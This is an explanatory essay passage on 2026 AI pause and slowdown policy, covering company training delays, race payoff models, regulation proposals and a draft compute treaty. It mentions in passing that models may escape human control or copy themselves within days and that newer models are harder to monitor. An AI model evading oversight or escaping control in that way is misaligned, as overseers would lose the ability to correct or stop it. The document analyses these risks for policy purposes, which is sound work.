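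Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. But it notes that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A company can face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. It criticizes Anthropic for describing the delay to investors as a business risk and later presenting it to the public as leadership on safety.

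Anthropic did not delay products that brought in money. It released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. By Gan's numbers, a complete pause would remove about 11 percent of the later hazard if it lasted six weeks, and about 3 percent if it lasted 11 days, as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's pause was not complete, but so many people moved to safety work that the company may have learned more per week than Gan assumed.

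METR's access to Anthropic is also limited. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with employee-like access, could in principle check a delay as it happened. Both companies have promised to admit such evaluators, but according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, neither has let them see everything an employee can, partly to protect its trade secrets.

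### Did the thresholds change anything?

Thresholds and safety tests changed how companies released their models. OpenAI gave up a nearly finished model because of how it behaved in tests. Amodei says Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June and probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted in June that Anthropic really wanted to slow down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The November delay is modest evidence against his view, because Anthropic delayed without waiting for its rivals.

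Companies have also changed their rules. Anthropic removed the commitment that could have forced it into a long halt. In 2023 OpenAI planned to track persuasion and autonomy among the main dangers. By 2025 it was handling persuasion outside its framework and had put long-range autonomy in a research category that had no thresholds yet. Better knowledge can justify such changes, and OpenAI argued that its remaining categories were the ones it could measure well. But a company that writes its own rules can also find plausible reasons to drop the ones that constrain it.

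OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows that a company can keep to its own safety framework and still release a model that crosses one of its thresholds. Astra was the first model that OpenAI released to outsiders after finding that it met the High threshold for self-improvement. The framework required adequate safeguards for such a model, not a halt, and OpenAI judged that it had them. OpenAI increased its monitoring and publicly acknowledged that the model had met the threshold.

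Most of the halts in training came after something had gone wrong. Stopping then is still useful when the damage is limited, and OpenAI's September pause exposed flaws that might have caused a worse accident later. Anthropic's November delay is the clearest exception, but Anthropic alone decides how long it lasts.

On the day he announced the delay, Amodei wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he believes this or how he would find out he was wrong. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came closer to an answer in a statement a few hours later. They proposed that a company have to prove it is protected against the risks of each new level of capability before moving to it, and that the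 first test be whether people can see and understand what a model is doing. By OpenAI's measurements, its latest model was in some respects harder to monitor than the one before.

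## Can a company or a country slow down while its rivals go on?

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026, it did not know whether its rivals were being equally careful. The company says the pause had a "real competitive cost", as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports. A developer that slows down alone takes the whole competitive loss, while everyone shares the extra safety. Each developer and each country therefore has a reason to leave the caution to others.

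In the table below, two countries choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. The numbers are invented. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **A races** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If superintelligence is harmless, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between people and AI. Both race and each gets 5, though each would get 8 if neither raced.

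Now suppose that each country that races may cause a disaster worth −30 to both. A's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks such a disaster is.

| Chance that a racing country causes disaster | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races | Best choice for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Hold 8, race 10 | Hold 0, race 5 | Race |
| 10% | Hold 8, race 6 | Hold −3, race −1.7 | Do what B does |
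| 20% | Hold 8, race 2 | Hold −6, race −7.6 | Hold back |

If the risk of disaster is below 5 percent, A should race whatever B does. Above about 14 percent, A should hold back even if B races, because a second racer would make disaster much more likely. Between the two, A wants to do whatever B does, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to hold back. Forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI run from about 0.1 to about 20 percent, a range that includes all three cases.

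The 14 percent threshold exists only because a second country in the race adds to the risk. If the risk were the same however many countries raced, A would gain nothing by holding back while B went ahead.

### Four strategic worlds

In a May 2026 paper, Roussel and colleagues use a fuller model to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. In the model, each of two states either races or pauses to make its work safe. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state carries no such risk and can still win, but it is slower. If the two states are equal, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

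Write C for how bad a catastrophe would be, in units where a safe victory is worth 1. If the rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C > (0.85 × W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

W is the winner's advantage, which is 1 if the loser gets nothing. L is the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. σ measures how uncertain the technology is, and the more uncertain it is, the more the race depends on luck. The table shows the four situations, or "worlds", that Roussel and colleagues distinguish, with examples calculated from their formulas using W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

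| World | What the states do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, C below 1.6 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | Equal rivals, C from 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Equal rivals, C above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | Leader has a 90% chance of winning, C from 1.0 to 3.7 |

In the Subversion example, the side that is behind has a 10 percent chance of winning if both pause and a 33 percent chance if it races while the leader pauses. A leader's caution can therefore tempt its rival to be reckless.

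A moratorium becomes easier when there is less to win or when luck plays a larger part. Equal rivals both pause once C exceeds 8.9. That threshold falls to 5.9 if the loser would still get 30 percent of the benefit, and to 2.2 if σ, which represents luck, doubles to 0.2.

These thresholds are surprisingly low. A government that believed in a 15 percent chance of extinction would probably rate extinction as more than nine times as bad as victory was good, and in the model its best choice would then be to pause whatever its rival did. This suggests that governments race mainly because they don't believe the risk is nearly that high, and less because their rivals force them to. If so, better evidence of the danger could do more to bring about a moratorium than better diplomacy.

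The model makes pausing look too attractive in one respect, because in it, a pause removes all the risk. It also has only two countries, each of which decides once and acts like a single person. Roussel and colleagues expect that more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium, and they note that an American government faces an election every four years.

They argue that leaders increasingly fear losing control of AI, citing an American executive order on AI safety, a declaration by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in England, and new government safety institutes. But these examples date mostly from 2023 and 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

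### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous launch can happen even if no developer wants to beat the others. Suppose ten developers each have a system that is too dangerous to launch. All of them want to do the right thing, but each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging its system safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one launches is about 65 percent.

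When anyone can act alone, the most optimistic person decides for everybody. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but any developer that still thought safe AI was possible would carry on.

One remedy is for each developer to launch only if most of the others agree. In the example, the chance that at least six of the ten make the same mistake is about 1 in 7,000. That figure holds only if they judge independently, but AI developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all ten always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous launch would be 10 percent with or without a vote.

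Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If ten developers each had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe system dangerous, they would block 65 percent of safe launches.

### Calls to slow down

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the AI laboratories refused. The laboratories carried on, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The letter also warned that competition was pushing companies to cut corners on safety, and some of the companies now say so themselves.

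The October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence went further, because it set no end date. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed it. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute replied that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", and pointed to China's Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment. No government adopted the ban.

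On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the industry to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies, and then cooperation between countries. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Amodei's main position did not change, though Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the sequel of 30 November he still called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and because AI's benefits are great.

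The sequel instead asks Congress to regulate companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News lists its five principles:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model and before they use it internally, as well as before release, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and officials could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
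- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- After a large advance, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
- Officials could stop training or release if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards.

Amodei wants a law because voluntary measures will not reach every company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A law could also end most of the race among American companies, since none would fall behind the others by waiting. It would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei estimates are at most six to 12 months behind.

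Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds all this far too little. He compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow to 50. After reading that Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait for now, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI will go through six more generations of self-improvement before reaching a critical level. Six 14-day waits would then total 12 weeks, and the proposed legal waits would total between 12 and 18 months. These are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

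### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

Hours after Amodei's sequel appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose limiting how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, with a limit that society could raise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might escape human control if people could no longer understand it. They add that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

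A limit like this needs a measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of about 10, and better models score lower. Perplexity takes little computation to calculate and has fallen steadily as models improved.

But it is a poor guide to how a model compares with people, and it does not capture the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The figures OpenAI has published come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal also does not specify who would enforce the limit.

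Publishing such figures could even make the race worse. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competitors who know more about one another's progress can have more reason to skimp on safety. Companies that want to build trust would do better to show one another their safeguards than to share these figures.

### What governments have done

By mid-September 2026 President Trump had rejected guardrails on AI, saying the only one it needed was a strong and smart president. But on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Controls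 and auditors might catch a careless company, but they don't solve the problem in the payoff table, because a company that follows the rules can still race.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Washington calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's official statement calls them an AI dialogue, according to Reuters. Neither government promised to limit anything. Such a channel is most useful in the world Roussel and colleagues call Trust, where each side would hold back if it could believe the other would too. It would also let one government explain an accident before the other mistook it for an attack.

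Other companies have not slowed down. Google released four leading models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a strongly partisan account. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has suggested that an industry-wide slowdown is unnecessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns.

### What a treaty could look like

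Scher and colleagues think a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone. If China paused too, they expect another country to catch up within perhaps a couple of years. They have therefore drafted an agreement that the American and Chinese governments would lead and nearly every other country would join.

The draft would limit how much computing goes into training a model, measured in arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Smaller runs would remain unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that they would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Companies could keep offering the models they already had, but could train them further only up to 10²³ operations.

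Governments would enforce the limits by finding the world's AI chips and tracking new ones from the few factories that make them. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 such chips would need about two weeks to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the level at which the ban applies. Inspectors would have continuing access to the large sites to check whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. These checks would answer the objection that outsiders cannot tell the difference, but only if countries let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

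A government might still hide some chips. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. But a run of 10²⁶ would take it more than six years, so the low limit gives inspectors time to find the cluster before it trains a much larger model.

The draft also bans research into better ways to train general AI, because the amount of computing needed to reach a given ability has been falling to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in just over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills,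 so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for years, which is a reason to doubt how well this would work.

If a country broke the agreement or refused to join, the others could deny it chips and impose sanctions. The draft also allows stronger measures to disrupt its work, which could presumably include sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had solved alignment problems reliably for years, experts agreed that the methods would work for superintelligence, and a cautious project under worldwide monitoring was ready to take over. They think this could take decades.

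They admit several drawbacks. People would lose useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers. They answer that an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of it, which they consider a greater danger to freedom. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, so they suggest starting with small steps such as sharing information.

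The draft may already be somewhat out of date. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training will not be enough, and governments will also have to control how people use existing models. METR estimates that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, which suggests that this point is close or has already passed.

### How a pause could backfire

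In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most fall into four groups.

A pause might push the work into secret projects, into countries that cooperate less, or into military projects exempt from the rules. How much this matters depends on who would take over. Suppose a careful developer would launch with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe today and 5 percent after a pause, while a careless rival would launch at 20 percent. The pause lowers the overall risk if the chance that the rival launches first is below one third. Governments can reduce that chance by restricting chip sales, since a rival can do little without chips, and by applying the pause to their own armed forces. Applying it to armed forces is much harder, because armies are reluctant to admit inspectors.

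**Sudden catch-up.** Engineers might keep improving chips and methods during a pause in training, and developers could then use all the improvements at once when it ended. If a developer's computing power doubled every six months and better methods cut the computing needed to a third each year, a two-year pause would allow a jump to the equivalent of 144 times today's training run. People would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. The best remedy is to lift the limit on training gradually. If it rose threefold every six months, the jump would be spread over more than two years. But someone would have to enforce the limit during that time, when companies would have the most to gain by breaking it. Restrictions on chips and research, like those in the draft treaty, would make the jump smaller.

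**Campaigners for a pause can lose credibility.** If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. If people ignore the warnings and nothing terrible happens, the campaigners look foolish. A badly designed pause could also create paperwork without improving safety, or start a political fight in which the industry plays down the danger. The 2023 letter is a mild counterexample, because developers ignored it, yet three years later the heads of two leading companies were calling for a slowdown themselves. Campaigners can protect their credibility by saying in advance what a pause is meant to achieve, as the biologists did in 1974, and by not claiming that disaster is certain without one.

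Bostrom worries that a temporary pause could harden into a lasting ban, and that the heavy surveillance needed to enforce it could push the world towards totalitarian rule. The first worry has some basis in the draft treaty, which requires both the United States and China to agree to any change in its limits, so either could keep them from being loosened. An automatic end date would prevent this, but either country could then end the restrictions by refusing to renew them, even if superintelligence was still dangerous.

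In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives an argument for surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb in a kitchen and only one person in a million wanted to use it, there would still be 8,000 such people. Preventing disaster might then require very close monitoring of everyone. Bostrom presents this as a possibility to take seriously and acknowledges that such surveillance could also support a tyranny.

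The argument supports early limits on AI more than it counts against them. As long as training a dangerous model takes thousands of specialised chips, governments can monitor data centres and leave homes alone. If research continues until an ordinary computer is enough, they will have to monitor everyone or give up control of such training. This reasoning holds only if such a model would be dangerous and the amount of computing needed to train one keeps falling.

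These risks also depend on how a pause comes about. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, because that needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But leading developers are now only a few months ahead. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. This would gain much less time than the draft treaty, but it would also need far less intrusion, because it is easier to see that a data centre is idle than to tell what its chips are calculating.

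### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, thinks Amodei's rules would let the leading companies "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's summary, because only they can afford enough lawyers. Complying with a complicated law costs a small company a much larger share of its income than a large one. A leader may also profit from anything that keeps the companies in their current order.

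The charge fits some proposals better than others. Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt until they became serious rivals. His waiting period seems likely to hurt the leader most, because it couldn't use its best model while others caught up. A licence that took years to obtain would do much more to keep newcomers out. A self-interested company can still give good advice, and many who want a longer halt, such as Häggström, have no AI company to protect.

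A better test of a company's motives is whether it supports rules that could hurt it. Amodei wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the regulations, and in many areas he would let states pass stricter laws than Congress. His stated position goes further than the draft law that Wiblin says Anthropic circulated privately. Anthropic's lobbying in Congress will show which of the two it supports.

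Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could switch it off. A regulator with that power could favour the government's friends or punish its critics. Clear legal grounds, time limits and court appeals would reduce this danger, but each also gives a company a way to delay an order to stop. If a model could escape or copy itself within days, officials would need to be able to stop it before the company's appeal was heard.
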